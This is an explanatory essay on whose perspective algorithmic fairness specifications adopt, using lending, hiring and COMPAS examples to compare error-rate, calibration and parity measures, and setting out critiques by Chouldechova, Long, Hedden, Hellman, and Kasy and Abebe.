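# Whose perspective is taken as the default in algorithmic fairness specifications

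## What a fairness specification contains and who is involved

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer systems that score, rank or select people do so fairly. Banks use such systems to choose borrowers, employers use them to choose whom to interview, and courts use them to estimate who will be arrested again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that "fair" has its ordinary meaning here. People disagreed about what is fair long before computers existed.

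To check whether a system is fair, somebody has to define fairness, a disputed idea, as a set of conditions that can be tested with data. This set is called a fairness specification. Its author chooses the groups to compare, the outcome to compare them on, the measure, the baseline and the size of difference to tolerate. The author also has a position. In lending, for example, the author may work for the bank or a regulator, or may be an applicant the bank turned down. The default perspective is the position people write specifications from when nobody has argued for that position.

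### From application to decision

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications for loans of the same size. It has records of earlier borrowers' incomes and credit histories, and of whether they repaid their loans. A developer fits a statistical model to those records to predict repayment, which is called the model's target variable. For each new applicant, the model produces a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of repayment.

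The lender still has to pick a threshold, which depends on how much it loses on a default compared with what it earns on a repaid loan. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives a credit scoring example that assumes a default costs the lender six times what a repaid loan earns. An applicant who repays with probability p is then worth p − 6(1 − p) to the lender, which is positive only when p is above 6/7, or about 86%. So the lender rejects many applicants who would probably have repaid. A lender that lost less on each default could approve far more applicants using the same scores.

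In *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) argue that only a whole decision system can be fair or unfair, because a prediction affects people only when someone acts on it. They add that the people who build a model and the people who use it often work in different departments or companies. The developer and the decision-maker also have different aims, since the developer wants accurate predictions while the lender wants profit.

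The applicant is the decision subject, but the decision also affects other people. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes a family in which refusing one member a loan damages another member's ability to repay one. The usual ways of evaluating a model miss this effect because they treat each decision separately. Relatives like these are affected parties, whether or not the lender scores them.

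An auditor compares the system's behaviour with a specification, either on the lender's behalf or from outside. According to *Classification*, eight numbers are enough to check any of the most common measures if decision, outcome and group each take only two values. The auditor doesn't need to look inside the model.

A regulator can impose part of a fairness specification or withdraw it. Until 2026, US credit rules contained an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law, even without intending to discriminate, through a practice that had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that test in April 2026 (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*), and the change took effect on July 21 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). Mortgage lenders still face liability for discriminatory effects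 under the Fair Housing Act, and some state laws keep it for other loans (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026). A federal specification for a car loan can now differ considerably from one for a mortgage. The rule remains in dispute because the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over it on October 29 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

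### What the author has to choose

The first part of a fairness specification is the target variable, such as repayment, which somebody has to define. In the Federal Reserve data that *Classification* uses, a borrower has a bad outcome if, within a set period, they were at least 90 days late on one or more accounts, or acquired a public record item or a new collection account. This definition can put a borrower who neglected one card bill in the same class as someone who stopped paying everything.

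A fairness specification also defines the groups to be compared. Its author divides people by protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race or sex. For credit, the US statute lists race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. An author who keeps to this list seldom has to defend the choice of attributes.

The measure determines which people within each group the author compares: all applicants, only those who would repay, or only those who got a loan. The author also needs a baseline, which can be another group, a fixed standard for every group, such as a maximum error rate, or the loan officers the model replaced. To compare two groups, the author must also decide which of their members count as alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a lender that refuses a Black applicant and accepts a white one who earns more. If income is a legitimate ground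 for the difference, the two applicants are not alike, and the refusal does not show that the lender treated like cases differently. If lower income is part of what it is to be Black in that society, as some philosophers of race hold, the lender may have treated like cases differently.

Tolerance is easier to quantify. One common version, which some writers connect with the "80 percent rule" in US discussions of discrimination, accepts any approval rate that is at least four fifths of the other group's. If the lender approves 70% of one group, it must approve at least 56% of the other. An author who allowed a gap of only five percentage points would require at least 65%.

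Finally, the author sets the boundary of the system, which may include the model alone, the model with its threshold, or the advertising and loan terms as well. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a test covering only applicants will miss discrimination that kept people from applying. They also point out that a choice between "grant" and "refuse" leaves out options such as a longer loan at lower interest, and comparing approval rates does not account for those options.

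### The confusion matrix and the measures

A confusion matrix is a table that sets decisions against outcomes. Write Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay and D = 1 for an applicant who gets the loan. With invented figures, the lender's 1,000 applicants might fall out like this:

| | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would default (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan granted (D = 1) | 640 true positives | 60 false positives | 700 |
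| Loan refused (D = 0) | 160 false negatives | 140 true negatives | 300 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Four measures come directly from the table. P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 0) is the probability that a person who would default gets a loan.

| Measure | In words | In symbols | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all applicants who would repay | P(Y = 1) | 800/1,000 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Among those who would default, the share who get a loan | P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 0) | 60/200 = 30% |
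| False negative rate | Among those who would repay, the share whom the lender refuses | P(D = 0 ∣ Y = 1) | 160/800 = 20% |
| Positive predictive value | Among those who get a loan, the share who repay | P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1) | 640/700 = 91% |

The denominators cause most of the confusion. The false positive rate divides the 60 people who got loans but would default by all 200 who would default. Dividing the same 60 by the 700 people who got loans gives about 9%, the share of loan recipients who would default. The labels also depend on the target variable. If the developer had chosen default as the target, the 160 creditworthy people without loans would be the false positives.

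To turn these into fairness measures, the author calculates them for each group and compares the results. Let A stand for the group, a and b for any two groups, and S for the score.

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, holds when the lender approves the same share of each group: P(D = 1 ∣ A = a) = P(D = 1 ∣ A = b). It does not depend on who repays. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a lender could select carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still satisfy the criterion. They also object that when base rates of repayment differ between groups, a lender would violate it by approving exactly those applicants who would repay.

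Their own proposal is equalised odds: P(D = 1 ∣ Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 ∣ Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1. This means the groups have the same false positive and false negative rates. The lender with perfect foresight always passes this test. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only that applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group.

A score is calibrated within a group when P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, A = a) = s, so that of the applicants in that group with a score of 0.9, nine in ten repay. *Classification* reports that ordinary training often produces calibration without any extra effort, as long as the model can predict group membership from the other data. Its example is an off-the-shelf model that predicts income from US census survey data for California, Texas and Florida. The model's scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups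 and for men and women. A lender may therefore pass one of the standard fairness tests without having done anything about fairness.

According to *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026), formal measures such as demographic parity and equalised odds still dominate the field. But when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect system cannot in general satisfy all of these measures, so somebody has to choose which ones it should satisfy.

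In practice, unlike in this invented example, a lender knows the top row of the matrix but only the total of the bottom row, because it cannot observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid. It can calculate its positive predictive value from its own records, but it has to guess its false negative rate, the figure a creditworthy applicant would care about most. One approach, which Mitchell and colleagues describe but doubt, is to trust past decisions and assume that everyone who was turned down would have defaulted. In the table, that assumption moves the 160 rejected creditworthy applicants into the default column and lowers the false negative rate from 20% to zero, even though no applicant is treated differently.

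### Three things "perspective" can mean

When people ask whose perspective a specification reflects, they may be asking whose interests count in it. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) gives each party its own utility function, which measures how well a lending policy serves that party. The lender's utility is expected profit, and the applicants' utility is averaged by group. A third function belongs to a "social planner", such as a regulator, who judges how evenly the applicants' utility is spread across groups. How much utility the lender gives up depends heavily on the planner's theory of justice. On a German credit dataset, with separate thresholds for each group, the lender could keep about 98% of its maximum utility if the planner looked only at how the worst-off group fared, but less than 75% if the planner insisted on equal utility for all groups.

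"Perspective" can also mean what someone can observe from their position. A lender sees thousands of files but has no repayment data on the people it refused, while an applicant sees one refusal and knows a great deal about their own life. *Causal Humility* (2026) argues that affected communities may know about discrimination and informal practices that administrative data record poorly. It adds that such knowledge isn't mere opinion just because it comes from a particular position, since evidence can still count against it.

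The last sense is a standpoint, a term from feminist philosophy. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, distinguishes it from a perspective, which everybody has simply by having a social position. A standpoint is a critical awareness of how an unjust social order sustains itself, and people have to work to achieve it. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, describe this work as a collective process of reflecting on oppressive structures and resisting them. Standpoint theorists claim that the standpoints marginalised groups achieve in this way give better knowledge of some matters, but this claim is disputed and separate from the definition.

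The lending example shows that what a person knows, whether her interests count and whether she has a standpoint are separate matters. Mitchell and colleagues note that some measures of credit history count only loans from formal banking institutions, while immigrant communities have, at least historically, made more use of informal lending. An applicant who borrowed from a neighbourhood savings circle for ten years and never missed a payment knows of a repayment record that the lender can't see. Her interests may still not count, because the lender may have set its threshold by profit alone. Her knowledge also doesn't by itself give her a standpoint, because she may attribute a refusal to bad luck.

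Now suppose the lender's directors decide to treat every refusal of a creditworthy applicant as a serious cost. Her interests now count, but the directors still estimate that cost from their own files, so they don't learn about the savings circle.

A standpoint might begin when a loan applicant and her neighbours compare their refusal letters, work out that the lender recognises only bank debt, and ask how that became the definition of a reliable borrower. None of them knew this from their position alone. Tilton would add that a loan officer from outside the neighbourhood could join in and reach the same understanding, though some standpoint theorists deny it. Even if they all reach that understanding, the lender might not change anything.

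Someone can write a specification without considering any of these three questions. The catalogue of definitions that Mitchell and colleagues compiled opens with a rule they call a default, which is to apply one threshold to everybody. That rule is compatible with simply maximising a utility function, and the decision-maker supplies both the function and the score. If this is typical, people who don't argue for a perspective assume the decision-maker's. Whether that matters depends on whether an author who started from another perspective would have written a different specification, and whether different people would then have got the loans.

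## One set of decisions judged by the decision-maker and by the person decided about

In the lending example, the lender can judge its 1,000 decisions by the positive predictive value, which is the share of its approvals that were right (91%). An applicant who would repay can judge the same decisions by the false negative rate, which is her chance of being turned down (20%). The lender's figure conditions on the decision and the applicant's conditions on the outcome.

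An early source for matching measures to people in this way is *21 fairness definitions and their politics* (Narayanan, 2018), a tutorial at a fairness conference. Narayanan aimed to make explicit the values behind each mathematical definition. He argued that looking for one true definition is not fruitful, because technical considerations can't settle moral debates. One listener's notes on the tutorial include the point that different stakeholders focus on different metrics.

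Mitchell and colleagues cite the tutorial when they connect equal false positive rates with the perspective of "innocent" defendants, meaning people whom the police would not arrest again. They suggest that measures conditioned on the outcome are closer to the view of the people a model evaluates, while measures conditioned on the decision are closer to the decision-maker's view. They also report the argument that it makes sense to group people by the decision because nobody knows the outcome when the decision is made.

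Teachers now use the same matching in class. *Value Cards* (2020), a kit about predicting reoffending, has students play a judge who wants high accuracy, a defendant who wants a low false positive rate, and a fairness advocate who wants little disparity between groups. Fairness measures compare rates, so the defendant's wish is not quite a fairness measure. A court could equalise false positive rates by wrongly flagging more people in the better-treated group, without making any defendant better off.

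### A hiring process that looks both lenient and harsh

Suppose an employer gets 1,000 applications from the east side of a city and 1,000 from the west side. Half of the east-side applicants could do the job well, but only a fifth of the west-side applicants could. Suppose also that someone later finds out whether each applicant was qualified, including those the employer rejected.

| | East side, qualified | East side, unqualified | West side, qualified | West side, unqualified |
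|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 425 | 125 | 140 | 120 |
| Rejected | 75 | 375 | 60 | 680 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 200 | 800 |

A manager who reviews the new staff finds that 23% of the east-side hires are unqualified (125 of 550), compared with 46% of the west-side hires (120 of 260). The manager might well conclude that the employer lowered its standards for the west side. The rejections seem to confirm this, since 17% of the rejected east-side applicants were qualified (75 of 450), compared with 8% of those from the west side (60 of 740).

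Qualified applicants see the opposite, because the employer rejected 15% of them on the east side (75 of 500) and 30% on the west side (60 of 200). Unqualified applicants also did worse on the west side, where 15% got a job, compared with 25% on the east side. These differences don't show up in overall accuracy, since the employer made the right decision for 80% of east-side applicants and 82% of west-side applicants.

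Both can be true because the base rates differ. The west side has 800 unqualified applicants and only 200 qualified ones. If the employer hired qualified and unqualified west-side applicants at the same rates as their east-side counterparts, it would hire 170 of the 200 qualified people and 200 of the 800 unqualified ones. The unqualified share of west-side hires, which the manager complains about, would rise from 46% to 54%.

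The choice of perspective therefore affects who gets a job. An employer that looks only at its own hires has a reason to be stricter with applicants from the west side, and would probably turn away more of the qualified people there. If it looked at qualified applicants instead, it would have a reason to be more lenient with the west side, though it would also make more bad hires.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

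Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected the two views with one equation. Take a group of N applicants, of whom a share p are qualified. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value. The employer hires every qualified applicant except those it wrongly rejects, which makes N × p × (1 − FNR) people. Since PPV is the qualified share of all hires, the employer also takes on (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people for each qualified one. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of unqualified hires. Dividing that by the number of unqualified applicants, N × (1 − p), gives the false positive rate, and N cancels:

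FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the east side, the three factors are 1, 0.294 and 0.85, which multiply to 0.25. For the west side, they are 0.25, 0.857 and 0.70, which multiply to 0.15. These products are the false positive rates in the table, 125/500 and 120/800.

The factor p/(1 − p) depends only on the applicants, so the employer can't change it by selecting differently. If both groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the employer never hires anyone unqualified. If the employer gave the west side the same PPV and FNR as the east side, it would hire 170 qualified west-side applicants and 50 unqualified ones. An unqualified applicant would then have a 25% chance of a job if she came from the east side and a 6.25% chance if she came from the west.

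*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. Three conditions can all hold only if base rates are equal across groups or the predictions are perfect: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who don't. Even for the conditions to hold approximately, the data must come close to one of those two cases. Neither result depends on a computer, so both also apply to a panel of human interviewers.

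### The COMPAS dispute

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to be arrested again. Judges in parts of the United States have used it in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and called the tool "biased against blacks", although race was not one of its inputs. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, denied that it was biased.

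A "positive" in this dispute is a prediction of rearrest, so the error that hurts the defendant is the false positive, whereas in hiring it was the false negative. ProPublica counted scores of 5 and above as high risk. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) reproduces ProPublica's error rates and some of the counts behind them. Combining these figures with Chouldechova's group sizes gives the rearrest rates among people with high and low scores.

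| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: among those not rearrested, share scored high risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate: among those rearrested, share scored low risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value: among those scored high risk, share rearrested | 63% | 59% |
| Among those scored low risk, share rearrested | 35% | 29% |

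ProPublica relied on error rates. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants had received a high-risk score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants. Northpointe replied that a high-risk score was about equally likely to be right for either race. Other researchers added that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that each score from 1 to 10 corresponded to roughly the same rearrest rate for both groups.

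As in the hiring example, the direction of the disparity depends on which figures are used. High-risk scores were right slightly more often for Black defendants than for white defendants, and low-risk scores were wrong more often. Someone who looked only at what the scores predicted could think COMPAS a little lenient towards Black defendants. But among defendants who stayed out of trouble, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been scored high risk.

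ProPublica counted people who scored above 4 as high risk. Critics said this cutoff was too low, but Chouldechova showed that the gap persisted at a cutoff of 7. Among people who were not rearrested, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

She also calculated how the gap could affect sentences. If a judge gave the maximum sentence to everyone with a high-risk score and the minimum to everyone else, the difference in average sentence between Black and white defendants who would not be rearrested would equal the range of sentences multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With a range of ten months, ProPublica's figures give about two extra months for these Black defendants.

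If the Black false positive rate were lowered to the white one while the positive predictive value was held at the white level of 59%, the tool would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who would be rearrested, up from 28%. Chouldechova thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let the predictive values differ, for instance by setting a separate cutoff for each group.

The dispute is now ten years old, but researchers still test new methods on the Broward County data. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) uses it to test a method that declines to classify uncertain cases. With a target error rate of 25%, the method left 64% of people unclassified on average. A defendant worried about a false label might welcome that, but a judge still has to decide those cases.

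Similar gaps exist in other systems. Prison staff in Catalonia have used a risk tool called RisCanvi for more than 15 years. According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), it has a high false negative rate and significantly different false positive rates for nationals and foreigners.

### Whose interests each measure serves

The people being decided about have a strong interest in calibration as well as in error rates, even though predictive values may seem to be the decision-maker's concern. Long imagines a version of COMPAS in which a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and a 60% chance for Black defendants. A judge who doesn't know this detains everyone who scores 8 or more. A Black defendant with a score of 8 then has a 40% chance of being detained needlessly, compared with 20% for a white defendant with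 the same score. Checking what the scores mean for each group would protect the Black defendant.

Subjects also care how other people will read their scores. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) describes an exam that measures women's knowledge more reliably than men's. If many ill-prepared men get good grades, a well-prepared man's grade no longer shows that he knows more than they do. Hellman accepts that this harms him, but she doesn't think it is unfair to men compared with women. An employer who can't tell which candidates are men will doubt a well-prepared woman's grade just as much.

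That answer works only while the employer doesn't know. In the hiring example, colleagues who know where the new staff live might doubt all 260 west-side hires, because nearly half of them are unqualified. The 140 qualified hires would have a reason to want a stricter standard for the west side, while the 60 qualified west-side applicants who were rejected would want a looser one. Both groups come from the same neighbourhoods and are equally able, and their interests differ only because of what the employer decided.

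Other subjects may not care about either kind of measure. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a person may prefer one decision whatever the outcome would be, as most defendants would prefer release. Such a person has more reason to compare release rates across groups, as statistical parity does. Decision-makers, too, care about error rates when mistakes harm them. An employer loses money by rejecting good workers, even if it never learns who they were.

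The decisions also affect people the system never scores. Long notes that needless detention can harm a defendant's family and community, while a mistaken release puts other people at risk. A court's threshold, like the lender's, depends on how it weighs the harms of the two errors. If correct decisions cause no harm, Long's formula for the best threshold reduces to the harm of a needless detention divided by the combined harm of a needless detention and a mistaken release.

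Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. A court using the 2.6 ratio would detain anyone with more than a 28% chance of rearrest, and a court using 15 would detain anyone above about 6%. Hellman cites the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Blackstone was writing about convictions, but if courts applied his ratio to detention, the threshold would be about 91%. Possible crime victims and defendants who would not reoffend could accept the same risk scores and still disagree about whether to detain most of the people whose scores fall between these thresholds.

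Counting possible victims can also change the racial comparison. Hellman discusses the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who asks whether a tool does more good than harm to a minority group as a whole, including members it never scores. Victims and offenders are often of the same race, so detaining more Black defendants might protect other Black people.

Hellman replies with another exam, which gives low grades to many well-prepared men. This helps unprepared men who never took it, because they face less competition for jobs. She expects readers to agree that this benefit doesn't make the exam fair to the men who took it. The example shows that helping one member of a group doesn't answer another member's complaint, but it leaves open how much weight a court should give to possible victims when it sets a threshold for everybody.

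### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

ProPublica took unequal error rates as a sign of bias. Long argues that they are not unfair in themselves, and his main example is a course with two discussion sections of 30 students each. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, while in Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In each section, 80% of the Bs the grader gives are correct.

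| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Bs the grader gives | 10 | 20 |
| Bs that should have been As | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that students like him were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as they would have been in Section 1. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the grader would have applied the same standard to his paper there. Long argues that if a higher error rate gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group, then it gives nobody grounds to complain of unfairness.

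The argument depends on what else would change if Filbert changed sections. His paper and grader would stay the same. The hiring example is less clear. If the employer applies one standard without seeing addresses, a qualified west-side applicant would gain nothing from having an east-side address. If the employer treats a west-side address as evidence against her, she would gain something, and by Long's own test she may have a complaint. Error rates of 15% and 30% could occur in either case.

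Criminal records raise a further difficulty because a person's group may affect this evidence. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a Black defendant might have a shorter record if he were white. Long accepts that biased policing can make COMPAS scores a distorted measure of reoffending, but he would correct that distortion directly rather than aim for equal false positive rates.

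One reason Long gives is that equal false positive rates can hurt the people they are meant to help. Suppose a government used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. To equalise false positive rates, it would have to set a higher threshold for Black defendants, and some of them would be denied money that white defendants at the same risk received. Long allows that error rates can matter indirectly. When many people in a community are already needlessly detained, each additional case may do more harm, and that could justify a higher threshold for detaining its members.

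In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) extends the criticism to almost every statistical measure of fairness. He imagines giving people coins at random, each labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigning each person to one of two rooms. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
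| Coins, by chance of heads | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The predictor ignores the rooms and makes the best possible use of the labels, so Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair. It makes more mistakes in Room B because the coins there are closer to 50%. Of the eleven criteria he considers, it violates all but calibration within groups, even though the two rooms have equal base rates. The example therefore counts against Northpointe's preferred measure, equal positive predictive value, as much as against ProPublica's.

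Hedden claims only that a fair predictor can fail these tests, and one example is enough to establish that. He doesn't claim that defendants are like people with coins. Race, unlike a room, has been a basis of oppression and affects the characteristics used in a prediction. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published a summary of a reply that accepts that a fair predictor can fail the tests, but argues that they remain relevant to some of today's most widely used decision systems and may even be necessary for them. Hedden's argument is about predictions, not how people use them. He says a court could use a fair prediction unfairly, and he suggests different thresholds for different groups as one possible remedy.

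Hellman's article appeared before Hedden's, but its argument can serve as a reply to his defence of calibration. She argues that equal predictive value helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant, whereas fairness mostly concerns how the judge treats him, which also depends on how harmful mistakes would be. Her example is a doctor who treats a baby for rabies after a bat gets into the house. The doctor thinks infection is very unlikely but treats the baby anyway because untreated rabies is fatal.

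Hellman therefore compares the ratio of false positive to false negative rates across groups. In ProPublica's figures, it is about 1.6 for Black and 0.5 for white defendants. This makes it look as if COMPAS treats mistaken release as the worse error for Black defendants and needless detention as the worse error for white ones. Hellman warns that this is misleading, because a group with a higher base rate tends to have more false positives even under a single standard.

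All three philosophers deny that a gap in error rates is unfair in itself, but allow that it can be evidence of unfairness. Hellman goes furthest in saying how officials should respond to that evidence. She thinks they have a reason to hesitate before using a prediction, even an accurate one, when its error rates differ greatly between a historically mistreated group and others. Suppose Black defendants more often left school early because their schools were worse, and leaving school early predicts rearrest. A court that detains them on that basis uses one injustice to justify another, which Hellman calls compounding injustice. No one in Hedden's rooms has this complaint, because the coins were handed out at random.

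She also thinks the gap justifies spending more on checking the data than officials otherwise would. Arrest records reflect where the police look as well as who commits crimes, so the base rates of 51% and 39% may be wrong.

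## How the decision-maker's objective becomes the measure of merit

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about how to measure the fairness of COMPAS scores, but both compared the scores with rearrests. A defendant may care more about how many days he spends in jail, which neither side's measures included. Even the false positive rate, which comes closest to an innocent defendant's view, first divides defendants by the court's target variable.

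Kasy and Abebe (2020) argue in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that leading definitions of fairness make the objective of an algorithm's owner a moral standard. If so, an owner who pursues that objective efficiently will usually count as fair.

### Merit, outcome and a short proof

In this model, an employer decides whether to hire each applicant (W = 1) or not (W = 0). An applicant's "merit" M means only the quantity the employer cares about, such as how much revenue the applicant would add. Hiring someone costs c. The employer maximises E[W(M − c)], the average over all applicants, counting M − c for each person hired and zero for everyone else.

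Applicants care about something else, which Kasy and Abebe call Y. For a job applicant, M might be productivity and Y income. For a defendant, M is reoffending and Y is time in jail. (In the earlier formulas Y stood for the target variable, which is M here.)

The employer can't observe an applicant's merit M, so it predicts M from the applicant's recorded features and hires anyone whose predicted merit is above a threshold c. Its decisions satisfy predictive parity if the average merit of the people it hires is the same in every group. When merit is either 0 or 1, this means that positive predictive values are equal across groups.

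Now suppose that the employer predicts perfectly, that nothing restricts its choices, that merit is either 0 or 1, and that c lies between 0 and 1. Kasy and Abebe's Observation 1 is that the employer then satisfies predictive parity automatically:

1. Predicted merit equals actual merit, so the employer hires exactly those applicants for whom M is greater than c.
2. Since M is 0 or 1 and c is in between, those are the applicants with M = 1.
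3. The average merit of the people it hires is therefore 1 in every group.
4. The difference between any two groups is 1 − 1 = 0.

The proof doesn't depend on how many people in each group are productive. Suppose 100 people apply from the north of a city and 100 from the south, and 80 of the northerners and 20 of the southerners would be productive. If the employer hires exactly the 100 productive applicants, its hiring rates are 80% and 20%. It still satisfies predictive parity and, like any decision-maker with perfect foresight, equalised odds. If southerners are less productive because they went to worse schools, neither measure reflects that.

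The gap does violate statistical parity, since the southern hiring rate is only a quarter of the northern one. Kasy and Abebe therefore explicitly limit their criticism to measures that compare people of equal merit.

An employer can also satisfy predictive parity while acting on ordinary prejudice. If the employer disliked southerners and hired only 5 of the 20 productive ones, everyone it hired would still be productive, so it would meet the criterion. It would violate equal opportunity, because it would hire every productive northerner but only a quarter of the productive southerners.

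Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, proves that a similar result holds approximately when predictions are imperfect, as real ones are. As profit approaches its maximum, the employer's errors approach zero in every group, so the differences between groups shrink too. Kasy concludes that if firms maximise profit and predict well, algorithmic bias in the usual sense is probably not a central cause of racial inequality.

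However, the guarantee is weak for small groups. An employer that gets 1% of its decisions wrong makes two mistakes among these 200 applicants. If both mistakes are rejections of productive southerners, it turns away 10% of the productive southerners and none of the productive northerners. If there were only two productive southerners, it could turn away both with the same error rate. Predictive parity also restricts employers that predict badly, like the one whose west-side hires were unqualified 46% of the time. Observation 1 shows that the measure does not restrict an employer with perfect information, but no actual employer has that.

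### What equal treatment by merit leaves out

Kasy and Abebe make three criticisms of fairness measures based on merit. The most basic is that these measures justify any inequality that follows from merit, whatever caused the differences in merit. They illustrate this with an employer whose predictions improve. Suppose the employer in the city at first knows only where applicants live, and that hiring someone costs a tenth of what a productive worker brings in. Even southerners are worth hiring on average, so the employer hires all 200 applicants. Its hiring fails predictive parity, because 80% of its northern hires are productive and only 20% of its southern hires are.

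The employer then buys software that predicts productivity perfectly, and the employer keeps only the 100 productive workers. It now satisfies predictive parity, and its profit has risen by an eighth. But 100 people have lost their jobs, 80 of them from the south.

Kasy gives the example of a company whose algorithm passes over two Black employees for promotion because it predicts that one is more likely to have children and the other to look after elderly relatives, which might make them less available outside regular hours. An economist testifies that the company didn't discriminate, because the algorithm maximises profit as intended.

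Another criticism is that fairness measures are "narrowly bracketed", meaning that they consider how the system treats people but not what else has happened to them. For example, an employer might choose from 400 people in two equal groups, one of which has had a head start in life worth as much as a job. Half of each group is productive. If the government subsidizes hiring from the disadvantaged group, the employer hires all 200 of its members and the 100 productive people from the other group. Everybody then has a job, the head start, or both. If the subsidy ends, the employer hires only the productive half of each group. Its hiring now satisfies predictive parity, which it didn't before, but 100 people in the disadvantaged group have neither a job nor a head start.

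Kasy and Abebe also object that comparing groups hides inequality within them. In their example, one group is split evenly between merits of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the other between 1 and 2. With a cost of 0.7, the employer hires everyone whose merit is at least 1. Its hires have an average merit of 2 in the first group and 1.5 in the second, so it fails predictive parity even though it predicts perfectly and maximises profit. Observation 1 therefore depends on merit being binary. If a law required predictive parity, the employer could comply by rejecting everyone in the second group with a merit of 1, which would cut that group's jobs by half without adding any for the first group.

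They tested their argument on the Broward County data by estimating how COMPAS scores affected time in jail. They compared the actual scores with two alternatives. In one, they lowered every Black defendant's score by a point and raised every white defendant's by a point. In the other, everyone who would be rearrested got the highest score and everyone else got the lowest.

| | Scores adjusted by race | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
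|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, among Black defendants with high scores | 67% | 64% | 100% |
| Rearrested, among white defendants with high scores | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| Average days in jail, Black defendants | 49.1 | 53.0 | 65.9 |
| Average days in jail, white defendants | 36.9 | 29.5 | 42.9 |
| Racial gap in days | 12.2 | 23.5 | 23.0 |
| Range covering the middle half of all defendants, in days | 24 | 25 | 60 |

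Predictive parity improves from left to right. The racial gap in jail time nearly doubles between the adjusted and the actual scores, which supports Kasy and Abebe's argument. In the last step, their figures show the gap staying about the same and the spread across all defendants rising, although they write that inequality between the races also rises. The estimates also assume that defendants with the same recorded features were otherwise comparable, whatever their scores, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption.

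Many people would still prefer perfect prediction, because only people who go on to reoffend would get high scores. A measure of inequality in jail time does not capture this benefit, since it counts the days regardless of who serves them. Someone who thinks reoffenders should spend longer in jail will not share Kasy and Abebe's concern about the last column.

### Whose welfare a decision implies

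Kasy and Abebe want people to ask who chose the objective as well as whom it favours. An economist who designs a policy usually starts with welfare weights, which set how much a gain to each person counts, and looks for the policy with the largest weighted total. Kasy and Abebe propose starting with the policy instead and calculating the weights that would make it the best one.

Suppose a training scheme has one place left. The course would raise Ana's income by $2,000 a year and Ben's by $5,000, and the scheme picks Ana. If the scheme weights each person's gain, picking Ana is the best choice only if her weight is at least 2.5 times Ben's. More generally, treating someone is worthwhile only if their weight times their gain is at least the cost of treatment, c. Treating Ana but not Ben then implies that Ana's weight is at least c/2,000 and Ben's is at most c/5,000, so hers is again at least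 2.5 times his.

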